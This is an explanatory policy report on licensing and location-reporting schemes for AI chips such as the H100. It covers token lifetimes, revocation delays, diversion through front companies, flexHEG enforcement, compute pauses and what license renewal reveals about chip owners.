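How long a token lasts depends on its cycle allowance and the chip's clock speed. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, an allowance of 10^15 cycles lasts about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. The H100 PCIe card has a base speed of 1.125 billion cycles a second and a maximum of 1.755 billion, so the token would last between 6.6 and 10.3 days on that card.

The token also caps the amount of computing. At the H100's top speed, one that lasts 6.8 days allows roughly 6 × 10^20 operations.

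Short tokens give the issuer more control, but the chip may not have enough memory to keep track of them. Petrie's most secure way to record used tokens is to burn fuses, which are bits that can change from 0 to 1 but not back. Chips use the same kind of memory to record the oldest firmware version they will accept. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. Each used token burns at least one, so over its life a chip can't use more tokens than it has spare bits.

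A chip with 100 spare bits can use 100 tokens. To cover a five-year life of about 1,826 days, each token must last at least 18 days, or about 2.7 × 10^15 cycles at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The minimum is 61 days with 30 spare bits and six days with 300.

Those figures assume the chip never loses power. Each restart also burns a bit, because it forces the chip to start a new token. A chip that restarts once a month restarts 60 times in five years, which leaves 40 of the 100 bits for tokens that run out normally. If restarts come at random with an average gap of μ days, and a token lasts D days, the chip uses 1/(1 − e^(−D/μ)) tokens per gap on average. For 100 tokens to cover 60 gaps, D must be about 28 days.

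So 18 days is a minimum for a chip in a very stable data center, and a regulator would need to allow longer in ordinary data centers. Otherwise chips would run out of fuses before they wore out and stop working permanently, even though their owners had followed every rule.

### How long does a chip run after the issuer stops?

The revocation delay is the time the chip needs to finish its current token and every token its owner has saved. If *m* is the number of cycles left on the meter, *n* the number of unused tokens, *A* the allowance in each token and *f* the clock speed, then

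delay = (m + nA) / f

Suppose a chip has used half of a token that licenses 10^15 cycles, and its owner has saved four more tokens of the same size. The chip can run for another 4.5 × 10^15 cycles, or about 31 days at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Saved tokens count toward this total whether they are stored in the chip's memory or on a separate disk.

| Token length | No saved tokens | One saved token | Four saved tokens |
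|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Up to 7 days | 7 to 14 days | 28 to 35 days |
| 18 days | Up to 18 days | 18 to 36 days | 72 to 90 days |
| 28 days | Up to 28 days | 28 to 56 days | 112 to 140 days |

These times assume that the chip runs without interruption. A restart shortens the delay because it wastes the rest of a token. An owner can lengthen the delay by running the chip more slowly or by turning it off and saving the tokens for later, but neither increases the number of cycles the tokens allow. For a regulator worried about a particular model, the amount of computing the chips can still do may matter more than the date they stop. If 10,000 H100s each had five full tokens of 10^15 cycles, they could still do up to about 3 × 10^25 operations after the issuer cut them off.

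Saved tokens let an honest owner keep chips running through a network failure or delays at a slow licensing office, but they also delay any shutdown the regulator orders. If a data center holds two weeks' supply, the authority cannot stop its chips in much less than two weeks. Petrie leaves the number of tokens per chip to the regulator, who would have to weigh the paperwork of frequent renewal against the need to stop chips in an emergency.

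### When the chip has to send something

The delay grows if owners stockpile tokens, saving unused ones to keep their chips running after the issuer stops sending more. Suppose an issuer sends one week-long token every week, and an owner runs a chip only every other week. After a year the owner has 26 unused tokens, enough to run the chip for another six months after the issuer cuts it off.

Petrie's remedy is attestation. Before sending more tokens, the regulator could require a statement, signed with the chip's device key, showing that the chip has used the earlier ones. The statement would need to include only the highest license ID the chip has used, because the chip rejects every lower ID. If the issuer has sent tokens up to number 60 and the chip reports 58, at most two remain usable.

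Replaying an old statement wouldn't help the owner, because it would show less usage and make the stockpile look larger than it was. But an owner who stole the device key could sign a false statement that the chip had used all its licenses.

The remedy therefore gives a license-only chip a secret that attackers would want to steal. The signed statement must also leave the site, even if a person carries it out on a memory stick, so the chip no longer only receives information.

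Expiry dates could limit stockpiling without requiring the chip to report anything. If a token worked only in March, saving it until April would be pointless. But the chip would need a clock that keeps running when the power is off and that the owner can't turn back. O'Gara and colleagues include real-time clocks and secure power sources among the components that hardware-enabled rules may need. Firmware updates can't add these parts to chips that have already been sold.

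In Petrie's variant for chips that can't securely record used tokens, the chip makes a new request each time it starts up. This also prevents stockpiling, because nobody can sign a reply to a random number the chip hasn't generated yet. The revocation delay is therefore at most one allowance, and the chip doesn't burn any fuses. However, the issuer learns from each request that the chip has just restarted.

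Petrie also wants owners to provide a signed attestation at the start of the scheme, after installing the licensing firmware, proving that the chip can no longer go back to the older version. Without that proof, an owner could accept the update, collect tokens for months, and then reinstall the old firmware when the issuer stopped providing them.

### Which of these features does the H100 have?

Petrie rates firmware verification, rollback protection and secure memory as highly important, although a chip can request a license at every start-up instead of storing a record of used tokens. He gives medium importance to attestation, redundant meters and protection against physical tampering.

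| Feature | Evidence for the H100 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification | The chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed | Nothing obvious |
| Rollback protection | Nvidia's brief for the H100 NVL lists it | Proof that it withstands a determined owner |
| Secure memory | Rollback protection requires some, and the device key is in fuses | The number of spare bits |
| Attestation | The chip signs reports on its firmware | A field for used tokens |
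| Redundant meters | The chip probably has several clocks | A check that compares them |
| Tamper protection | Encryption defeats simple wiretaps on its connections | Defenses against sophisticated physical attacks |

Nertney describes attestation in detail, explaining that Nvidia burns a device key into each H100's fuses during manufacturing and destroys all other copies. The chip uses this key to certify a second key, which signs the attestation reports. Nvidia also plans to let sites with no outside connection check these reports locally, though their lists of revoked chips may be out of date.

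Rollback protection is less certain. Nvidia designed the H100 to resist rollback, but as the previous section described, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* casts doubt on whether the protection is strong enough. Outsiders find such claims hard to settle because, as the security analysis *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes it, Nvidia's confidential computing system is proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

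Security features vary among older chips, even within one model. Some rely on a separate security chip on the circuit board, which Nvidia calls the CEC. During a shortage of that part, Nvidia began selling versions of the A100 80GB PCIe and five other cards without it. According to Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, those cards keep secure boot and rollback protection but lose firmware attestation and key revocation. They could perhaps enforce a license, but their owners could not use firmware attestation to prove they had installed the licensing firmware. With the H100's generation, Nvidia moved the starting point of these checks onto the main chip.

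Even on a chip with every feature, the update works only if the owner installs it. For new chips, the factory can load the firmware and block older versions before sale. For chips already in use, Petrie suggests a legal requirement or, failing that, making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Neither condition would persuade a smuggler who has no warranty and doesn't apply for approval, so a firmware license would do little about chips that smugglers already have.

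### A license that Intel sold

Intel built much of this into a commercial product, Intel On Demand, which let customers pay to switch on parts of a Xeon server processor that were inactive when they bought it, such as circuits that speed up encryption and data compression. Intel offered a one-time activation and a pay-per-use plan.

Intel's license format resembles Petrie's. Each license contains a 64-bit ID, the number of the processor it belongs to and a list of the features it unlocks (Intel, 2022). The processor keeps a license count that can only increase. Its license memory can be updated only a limited number of times, a similar constraint to Petrie's fuses, and status flags show when updates have reached 50, 75 and 90 percent of the limit. The processor also limits how many times a license installation can fail between restarts.

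A meter counts how long the processor has been on, normally in seconds, and keeps a separate count for each paid feature. An outsider can use attestation to check that the license and usage records are genuine.

Lenovo's *Using Intel on Demand* (2024) describes how a customer obtained and installed a key. Lenovo emailed an authorization code, and the customer entered it on a website with the server's type and serial number and the processor's number. The site generated a key file, which the customer installed before turning the server off and on again. Customers who bought several keys had to install them in the order they acquired them. Uploading a report on the processor's state was optional. The processor itself didn't need to contact Lenovo.

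When a processor failed, the customer could enter the old and new processor numbers on the same site and get a key that moved the paid features to the replacement. Petrie's tokens would need a similar procedure for broken chips, though an owner would gain less from a false report. The issuer would stop sending tokens to the chip reported as broken, and the chip would halt when its saved tokens ran out. A processor falsely reported as broken would keep its features if it had a permanent Intel license.

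On Demand shows that a chipmaker can bind a signed license to one chip, deliver it as a file and keep a record that outsiders can check. It is much weaker evidence about enforcement. A one-time activation has no expiry date, and the pay-per-use meter is meant to charge customers rather than halt their machines. The processor does its ordinary work without any license. Someone who cracked the system would get a faster encryption circuit for free, which is worth much less than a working AI chip in a country that can't buy one.

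According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, Intel archived the licensing project's software repository in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Server customers had objected to paying again for circuits already inside processors they had bought. An export-control license would not charge them twice, but like Intel's licensing, it would restrict hardware they owned.

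### What would it cost to break?

The most damaging attacks on a licensing scheme work on every chip at once. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could write unlimited tokens, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators. The manufacturer's firmware key is just as valuable to an attacker. A flaw in one official firmware release could also let many chips run without valid licenses, because any chip whose owner had not yet blocked that version could keep running it indefinitely. Petrie recommends that independent researchers test the firmware and that chipmakers or governments pay rewards for reported flaws.

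Physical attacks must be repeated on each chip, so their cost grows with cluster size. The smuggled shipment to Russia in the previous section works out at about $37,500 a chip. Suppose a laboratory could disable the license check for $5,000 a chip but ruined one chip in ten. Each working chip would then cost about $47,200, a quarter more than the smuggled price, and a buyer with no legal source might well pay that. If disabling the check cost $50,000 a chip, with the same failure rate, each working chip would cost about $97,200, and renting chips abroad would start to look more attractive.

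Some defenses raise this cost without new hardware. The firmware can compare several meters and discard the rest of the current allowance if their readings differ. It can also check the allowance during operations the chip performs constantly and the owner can't easily avoid. Unannounced inspections add the risk of getting caught.

That risk matters only to some attackers. CNAS describes three kinds: those who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, and those who spend a lot and don't care who knows. Inspections and firmware might be enough to stop the first two. A government that openly seized a data center would have time, money and no fear of inspectors, so only much stronger hardware could stop it.

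Later proposals therefore move the protection into the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, mechanisms that chipmakers would add to AI chips with international agreements in mind. Petrie's 2025 off-switch design goes further on licensing by placing thousands of independent license-checking blocks across each chip, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them to recover most of its computing power. Such a design can't be added to chips already on the market.

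## Which governance goals can each design serve?

Some chip governance goals depend on gathering information, and others depend on stopping something. Ansari similarly sorts 20 proposed hardware mechanisms, classing location tracking as monitoring and remote disablement as enforcement. For most goals, one of the two designs is clearly the better fit.

| Goal | Reporting chip | License-only chip | Better fit |
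|---|---|---|---|
| Making stolen chips useless | May reveal its location if the thief connects it | Stops when its saved tokens run out | License-only |
| Detecting diversion | Raises an alarm when replies stop or slow down | Reveals nothing if a front company forwards tokens | Reporting |
| Capping an untrusted buyer's computing | Shows the excess afterwards | Stops at the allowance | License-only |
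| Learning of large training runs | Signed totals could reveal one | Tokens issued set only an upper limit | Reporting |
| Pausing AI development | Could show that chips are idle | Stops within days or weeks | License-only |
| Investigating an incident | Leaves a dated record | Leaves a count of tokens | Reporting |
| Assuring rival states | Could prove compliance, with hardware nobody has built | Assures both sides only if they issue tokens jointly | Neither alone |

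### Stolen chips

Theft is the easiest case for licensing because the owner wants the chips to stop. Once the owner reports the theft, the issuer stops sending tokens for those chips, and tokens meant for other chips won't work on them. Chips stolen from a warehouse before anyone has loaded a token never start. Location checks miss thefts at this stage. Thieves who take working chips from a data center also get any saved tokens, but 18 days' worth is about 1 percent of a five-year working life.

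O'Gara and colleagues suggest licenses for chips sold in countries where theft or illegal resale is likely. Thieves might not bother to steal chips they knew would soon stop working, provided they couldn't easily disable the license check.

A reporting chip offers much less protection against theft than a chip that needs a license to run. A stolen one might reveal its location if the thieves put it online, but they could train a model on it without an internet connection.

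### A front company diverts 1,000 chips

Diversion is harder to deal with because the registered owner itself moves the chips. Suppose a front company in Malaysia buys 1,000 H100s with official approval, runs them there for a month, then ships them to Shenzhen and keeps applying for tokens.

If the chips are license-only, the company requests 1,000 tokens a week through the issuer's web portal and gives its Malaysian address. The issuer signs the tokens, and the company emails them to Shenzhen. At 100 bytes each, they total 100 kilobytes. Each chip checks the device ID, license ID, allowance and signature, and all four checks pass because none depends on where the chip is. Requiring a fresh random number at each start-up wouldn't help, since the company could forward that too.

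The issuer would sign 52,000 tokens a year for smuggled chips without noticing anything wrong. At full speed, 1,000 H100s do about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year. Ansari explains that the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

If the 1,000 chips are reporting chips, they answer a landmark server in Singapore within a few milliseconds while they are in Malaysia. If they all go silent in the same week, ordinary failures can't be the cause, since those would disable only four or five of the chips in a year. A fire or a broken cable could be, and the company might claim that one occurred. If it reconnects the chips in Shenzhen, their replies will be too slow to show that they are still in Malaysia.

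The chips would keep computing while officials questioned the buyer. During a six-month investigation, they could do another 1.6 × 10^25 operations. The location checks in the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would alert officials but would not by themselves stop the chips.

### Adding inspections and a registry

An inspector in Malaysia could supply information the license issuer lacks, but the racks might hold replicas and the guide might be an impostor, as in the alleged Supermicro scheme. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of company representatives in advance and check that the equipment works. Serial numbers can be forged, so having a powered-on chip sign a statement with its device key is a stronger test.

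If the company has diverted all 1,000 chips, testing one is enough. If it has diverted 50 and replaced them with replicas, testing 20 at random would find a replica roughly two times in three, and testing 60 would find one about 96 percent of the time.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests, which would not require inspectors to travel. The Bureau of Industry and Security would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline is meant to show that the chips were already in the country. Meeting it is weaker evidence in places only a few hours' flight from China, since a courier could bring back one or two chips in time. A steady series of requests would be much harder to meet that way.

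Random requests need a chip registry. Avellar and Grunewald point out that US export records list what companies have shipped, not which chips are at each site now. A license issuer would have to keep part of such a registry anyway, because it needs each chip's ID to make a token. The registry also makes a single failed check much more useful. If one chip doesn't turn up, the issuer can stop sending tokens for the other 999 chips and look again at any other buyer with the same address.

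### Making tokens depend on location

The issuer could catch the front company without an inspector by requiring a location check before each renewal. After each check, the landmark server would sign a statement of the chip's maximum possible distance from it, and the owner would send that statement with the request for the next token. Once the chips were in Shenzhen, they couldn't get a statement that satisfied the issuer. If each token lasted a week and one had been saved, the chips would stop within two weeks. In that time they could do about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, compared with 3 × 10^25 in each year they ran undetected.

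O'Gara and colleagues also see a benefit for sellers. A government worried about smuggling through a third country might extend its export controls to that country, but if it could locate and deactivate diverted chips, it might let sales there continue.

A weekly check is less disruptive than the always-on mechanism in *The Closing Window*, since an outage matters only if it outlasts the saved tokens. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, similarly separates licensing from metering. A slow process, which needs a connection, signs a license with a budget and an expiry date. A fast process on the chip measures use against that budget without waiting for the authority. Attestation returns facts to the authority before its next decision.

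License renewal can also depend on evidence other than location. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest renewing licenses only after auditors receive evidence that the chips have followed the rules. They think modified firmware and verification software might be enough to do this without new hardware.

Under a combined scheme, an owner has to trust both the issuer of the tokens and whoever receives the reports. The front company could still defeat the location checks by copying device keys, but it would have to extract 1,000 of them instead of just forwarding emails.

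### Capping what a buyer can compute

A government might be willing to sell chips to a buyer it doesn't fully trust, as long as the buyer couldn't train a very large model. Suppose it allows a buyer with 1,000 H100s a total of 10^25 operations a year. That is 10^22 per chip, or about 17 tokens of 10^15 clock cycles each, enough for roughly 116 days at full speed. The issuer sends each chip 17 tokens that year and then stops. Reporting chips could show that the buyer had passed the limit, but only after the fact.

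The cap applies to the buyer rather than to the model, which is what a government usually cares about. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that developers could get around limits on individual chips by splitting a large training run into smaller pieces. A company-wide budget prevents this unless the company sets up front companies, each with its own budget of 10^25 operations. Ansari also lists several ways developers can get more from the same budget, including fine-tuning an existing model and training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one.

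### Finding large training runs and investigating incidents

Rules that depend on the size of a training run currently rely on developers' own reports. Ansari compared the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to check reported training computation. Signed totals from the chips would provide that check if chipmakers built a counter that owners couldn't alter.

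Cloud companies could look for large runs sooner with data they already collect. Ansari describes software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. Even with honest customers, an error rate of a few percent would produce hundreds of false alarms for a company checking 10,000 jobs.

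A license issuer knows much less. If it has sent a company tokens for 10^24 operations, it can be sure the licensed chips haven't done 10^25. If it has sent tokens for 10^26, it can't tell what the company did with them.

An investigation needs records from before anyone knew there was a problem. Suppose criminals use an unknown model to attack a power grid, and the police want to know who trained it. Location logs and signed totals would show which large clusters were running and how busy they were. The issuer's records would show which chips had tokens, but neither source would identify the model.

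A proposal that Ansari attributes to Yonadav Shavit would come closer. Firmware would regularly save a snapshot of the model during training and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the snapshot changes. Inspectors could later take logs from a sample of chips and check them against the developer's account of the training run. The model can't be read from the hashes, so chips could keep them until an investigator had a reason to request them. Methods for checking such records are still at an early stage.

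### A chip that checks its own work

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would go further by letting a chip enforce the rules itself. The chip would block a forbidden computation without having to report it to anyone.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can block instructions that break a rule. If someone cuts into the enclosure, the system erases its secret keys and permanently disables the AI chip, for example by blowing fuses across it.

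Take a rule that nobody may use more than 10^25 operations to train a model:

1. Each secure processor counts the operations its chip does for the model.
2. When the chip passes a partial result to another chip, the secure processor attaches a signed receipt stating how much computing went into that result.
3. When a chip combines several results, its secure processor adds up the receipts.
4. If the next step would take the total past the limit, the secure processor blocks it.

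A cluster of 10,000 H100s at full speed would reach the limit in just under 12 days and stop. The regulator wouldn't receive any message during those 12 days or afterwards.

**Changing the rules.** A flexHEG chip still needs licenses, but each one sets the oldest firmware version that may run, and a chip with older firmware stops until its owner installs an update. Petrie and colleagues suggest a three-month interval, so an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. If the chip measures time in clock cycles, owners could again stockpile licenses, and the suggested remedy is again a report of use.

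A set number of authorized parties, such as three governments out of five, would have to sign each update. The chips could always accept a return to basic rules that limited only cluster size, to keep the signers from making the rules ever stricter.

The updates could go to everyone at once, and a short 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, describes them as periodic broadcasts. Because a broadcast goes to everyone, the sender can't tell who has used it or cut off one smuggler. The front company's chips would keep running in Shenzhen, though still within the training limit. To stop them, the rules would need to cover location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) includes that option, in which a chip stops if it can't show that it is near a trusted landmark.

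**What outsiders can infer.** Even if flexHEG chips report nothing, a regulator that knows their rule and trusts their enclosures can infer that nobody has used them to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. It doesn't learn how many chips were running or what they did. An owner who wants to prove more can release a signed claim, and the secure processor can limit what the claim discloses, for example by replacing a full account of the training with the total number of operations or a statement that the total was below a limit. Applying for a higher limit would reveal more, because it would show that the developer plans a large training run.

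The 2024 design never sends information out without the owner's permission and review. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) also requires that there be no covert surveillance channels. This protects honest owners, but it also means the authority doesn't learn who has tried to break a rule.

A chip can't detect some facts that matter for governance, such as whether its owner is searching software for security flaws to repair them or to exploit them. Developers could also build a model from several networks that each handle certain inputs, an approach called a mixture of experts. Because the networks exchange little data, a chip training one of them has no simple way to detect that the network is part of a larger system. The remedy suggested in the 2024 report is for developers to give regulators basic information about their training runs.

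The memo argues that on-chip checks remove any need for chip registries, location tracking or inspections. The 2025 overview is more cautious and, I think, more realistic about the oversight needed beyond the chip. It expects that an international body would register all powerful AI chips and that factories would need monitoring. Otherwise, a state could build a secret data center using chips without secure processors.

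Some of the necessary technology remains unbuilt. Companies already sell tamper-responsive enclosures for small cryptographic processors, but enclosures for AI chips would have to handle far more heat. Engineers would also need to add up receipts without counting the same work twice and to encrypt the traffic between chips, which the 2024 report estimates would take about 3 percent of an H100's computing power. The report mentions a prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but its builders didn't intend it to be fully secure.

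The memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, and Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari still classed flexHEG as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. It now looks very unlikely to be ready by 2027.

### How quickly could licensing pause AI development?

Licensing could arrive sooner, and the 2025 proposal for a "Compute Pause Button" relies on it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, aims to let governments halt training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. Each chip would have a budget of operations. A regulator or treaty body would normally approve renewals of this budget, perhaps automatically, but could refuse them in an emergency.

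After being refused new tokens, a large developer could still do a lot of computing with the ones it held. The table shows the most that 100,000 H100s could compute.

| Tokens in hand when renewals stop | Operations still possible | Compared with the EU's 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^24 | Just under |
| 7 days | 6 × 10^25 | 6 times |
| 35 days | 3 × 10^26 | 30 times |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10^26 | 78 times |

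If tokens lasted a week and companies had saved none, a pause would prevent most of the remaining work on a training run that had months to go, but a run that needed only a few more days could finish. The pause would also affect companies unevenly, because one that had renewed its tokens the day before could keep running its chips nearly a week longer than a competitor whose tokens were about to run out.

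Refusing renewals would stop everything the chips do, including services that hospitals and businesses rely on, so officials might hesitate to do it. They could refuse tokens only to companies with large training runs, but would first have to know which companies those were. The proposal also allows officials to refuse renewal when a chip is moved to a prohibited country, but a token request doesn't reveal such a move. Al Ramiah and colleagues do include a chip registry, records of who holds each chip and identity checks on cloud customers. They compare the whole system to a tripod that collapses if one leg is missing.

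The longest delay would be in deploying the controls, before anyone could use them. Al Ramiah and colleagues say chipmakers could add licensing to existing chips through firmware within a year, but they rate this option's resistance to tampering as low and flexHEG's as high. FlexHEG, however, needs new or modified hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building it into every leading chip design would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development. On those estimates, if chipmakers started in January 2027, the transition would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

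The pause proposal cites a forecast that leading AI companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If that forecast is right, only the firmware version could be ready in time. That version's weak protection would matter most during a pause, because a company that broke the license check could keep working while its competitors had stopped.

Even then, some chips would be out of reach. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that neither location checks nor licensing can be added to chips that lack certain firmware, and this gap will last as long as those chips remain useful.

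### Assuring rival states

If the United States and China agreed to a pause, each would want to know that the other's chips had stopped. A licensing system run by the United States could stop chips in China, but China could not use it to check whether American chips had stopped. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest research on licenses that several parties issue together.

If *k* of *n* governments must sign each token, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing. Among five governments, one refusal halts everybody's chips if all five must sign, but it takes three refusals if only three must sign. Requiring fewer signatures protects each state from a single hostile government but makes a pause harder to start. Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype of this kind of joint control for training runs, and that it is unclear what should happen if one party doesn't respond.

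The states could instead agree to verify each other's conduct and leave the chips free to run. Petrie and colleagues compare this with a version of flexHEG that enforces the rules. With verification alone, a state could still break the agreement, but the others would find out. Enforced rules would be harder to abandon, though a state that makes its own chips could still leave the agreement gradually by producing chips without the mechanism.

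They argue that either kind of agreement could last if violations were detected quickly. In their model, states would comply if a violator had at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race that followed, and if states believed that an uncoordinated race carried at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and that winning would be less than 1.5 times as good as the present balance of power.

A simpler calculation, which counts the present balance as 1, victory as 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe as 0, gives nearly the same result. Breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so a state gains almost nothing by it. That value would rise to about 1.2 if slow detection raised the violator's chance of winning from 75 to 90 percent, and fall to about 0.8 if faster detection cut the chance to 60 percent. These figures are rough guesses about how governments think, but they show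 why early reports matter even when nobody can switch off the other side's chips.

Reports used to verify a treaty would have to cover how a state uses its chips, since location checks show only where the chips are. Ansari finds that the tools most useful for verification, such as tamper-resistant counters and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are among the least developed.

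Rival states would also need reasons to trust the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) starts with the non-technical conditions for such trust. The 2025 overview describes some practical steps. Experts from each side would review the designs and take apart sample components to check whether they matched those designs.

### Is it better to watch or to withhold?

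The argument for reporting depends on the front company's 52,000 tokens. An authority often doesn't know about a violation, so it can't refuse tokens because of it. In Epoch AI's central estimate, two-thirds of smuggled chips went undetected. Under licensing alone, their owners could probably have kept collecting tokens.

Supporters of licensing can reply that renewal makes a front company easier to catch. Today it can close as soon as it has delivered the chips. Under licensing it would have to stay in business for as long as the chips ran and make a false statement to the issuer every week. Even late discovery would be useful, because the chips would stop soon afterward. These advantages over a one-time sale depend on somebody eventually checking.

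The case for licensing is that it works without monitoring anyone, because chips stop working unless they receive a new license. Petrie and colleagues argue that on-chip enforcement could help where ordinary deterrence fails, as with terrorists who don't care about punishment or powerful states that can resist it.

The case for licenses is stronger against terrorists and smugglers than against powerful states, which are the owners most able to break the license check. Some owners also don't need a license that can disable their chips. A large cloud company that wants to keep buying chips has a lot to lose if its reports show a violation, so a warning may be enough. The same warning would matter less to a shell company with a rented office. A government could therefore require only location reports from established buyers, and make license tokens depend on location for new buyers in places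 where smuggling is common.

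## What does license renewal itself give away?

In 2024, CNAS presented operating licenses as part of a way to govern chips without secretly monitoring their users. That is accurate for a basic license, since the chip sends nothing without its owner's knowledge. But owners still have to renew, and Petrie acknowledges that his firmware design needs "occasional reporting and license entry." He thinks owners would probably prefer this to a system that let regulators monitor and control their chips remotely.

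How much the occasional reporting discloses depends partly on what the issuer asks for and also on metadata. Metadata is information about a message other than its content, such as who sent it, when, from where and how often.

### One renewal from request to delivery

Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s in one data center under Petrie's 2024 design, with tokens that each allow 10^15 clock cycles. A renewal might go like this:

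1. A script reads the device ID of every chip and saves the list to a file.
2. An employee logs in to the issuer's web portal, uploads the file and fills in the rest of the form.
3. The issuer checks that the company may use those chips, looks up the last license ID it sent to each one, and signs 10,000 new tokens.
4. The issuer passes the tokens to the chipmaker, and the company downloads them from the chipmaker's servers.
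5. The company loads each token onto the matching chip.

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| License issuer | Device IDs, the license count for each chip, the time, the network address, the employee's name, and any declared site or purpose |
| Other bodies that must also sign | At least the device IDs and allowances |
| Chipmaker | Device IDs, tokens, the time and address of the download, and its own sales records for the same chips |
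| Someone watching the network | Both addresses, the time and the size of each transfer |
| Anyone with a copy of a token | Device ID, license ID and allowance |

The second row is a side effect of requiring several regulators to sign each token, because each regulator that signs learns which chips the token is for.

The last row is there because a signature doesn't hide a token's contents. If the issuer numbers each chip's tokens consecutively, anyone who sees token 40 knows that the issuer has made 39 others for that chip, enough for about 265 days at full speed. O'Gara and colleagues describe a count that starts at zero for each chip operator, which could disclose more. If all of an operator's chips shared one count, two tokens issued a week apart and numbered 1,200,000 and 1,210,000 would show that the operator had received 10,000 tokens that week.

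### What the token needs and what an issuer might demand

To renew a license, the owner only has to supply the device ID, because the issuer sets the allowance and keeps the license count. Petrie treats questions about the owner's identity and the chip's location and purpose as optional.

An issuer that wants to be able to refuse renewals has good reason to ask for information about the user and the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would let officials refuse a renewal because of the chip's location, the user's links to a banned organization, or the user's failure to follow safety rules. Officials can't judge any of these from a device ID. CNAS also expects that licensing would need some way to track who owns the chips.

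*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a much more demanding version, in which chips would periodically share certificates about their workloads and lose some of their functions if no confirmation of receipt arrived in time. The license would then mainly enforce reporting, so it would no longer make sense to call the chip license-only.

A license request doesn't have to contain a device ID. In Petrie's 2025 off-switch design, each of the thousands of security blocks on a chip generates a random number that doesn't identify the chip, and the issuer signs a license for that number. To refuse a smuggler, the issuer would still need to know who was asking, so the owner would probably have to log in. Petrie also describes blocks without a random number generator, which instead combine a block ID with a count of the licenses the block has ever used. That request reveals both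 the chip's identity and the count.

Random numbers have a different problem because the owner can't check them for hidden data. Encrypted data looks random, so a dishonest chipmaker could build blocks that hide data in the numbers they send. A 128-bit number holds only 16 bytes, but 1,000 blocks on a chip would send 16 kilobytes in each round of requests, which is more than enough to hide an encryption key. Petrie lists secret extraction of data among the things his system must prevent, and suggests auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. A plain list of device IDs is safer in this respect because the owner can compare it with the IDs on record and confirm that it contains nothing else.

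### How busy are the chips?

An issuer that receives only device IDs can still estimate how much an owner uses its chips from the dates of the requests. If a token allows *L* cycles and the chip's clock runs at *f* cycles a second, the token lasts *L/f* seconds of use. If the owner needs a new token every *T* seconds, the chip's average use is

u = L / (fT)

If each token allows 10^15 clock cycles and the chip runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a chip that needs a new token every 6.8 days is in use all the time, and one that needs a new token every 13.6 days is in use half the time.

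This assumes that the meter stops when the chip has nothing to do. A simple cycle counter keeps counting while the chip waits for work, though chips often lower their clock speed when idle. Suppose an idle chip runs its clock at a fifth of the normal speed. The formula then overstates how busy the chip is, and an issuer that knew the idle speed could correct for it:

| Days between renewals | Busy time if idle cycles don't count | Busy time if an idle chip counts at one-fifth speed |
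|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | 100% | 100% |
| 8.5 | 80% | 75% |
| 13.6 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 34 | 20% | 0% |

If the clock doesn't slow down, a chip uses up its token in 6.8 days whether it is training a model or idle. Renewal dates then show only that the chip is switched on.

Changes in clock speed also make the estimate less precise. For the H100 PCIe card, a ten-day interval could mean that the chip is busy two-thirds of the time at its top speed, or all the time at slightly above its base speed. An issuer would learn more by comparing a company's interval with its earlier ones. If the interval falls from 11 days to seven and the company hasn't added a new kind of chip, its chip use has probably risen, even if the issuer can't tell exactly how high it was before.

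Owners can order tokens weeks early and save them, which makes the time between two orders a less reliable measure of use, but the long-run average still shows it. A chip in constant use needs about 54 tokens a year, so adding or using up a reserve of four changes the yearly estimate by only 7 or 8 percent. Owners can look busier by ordering tokens they don't need, but they can't order fewer than they use. If the issuer requires proof that a chip has used its earlier tokens, as some plans do to prevent stockpiling, it no longer has to estimate use.

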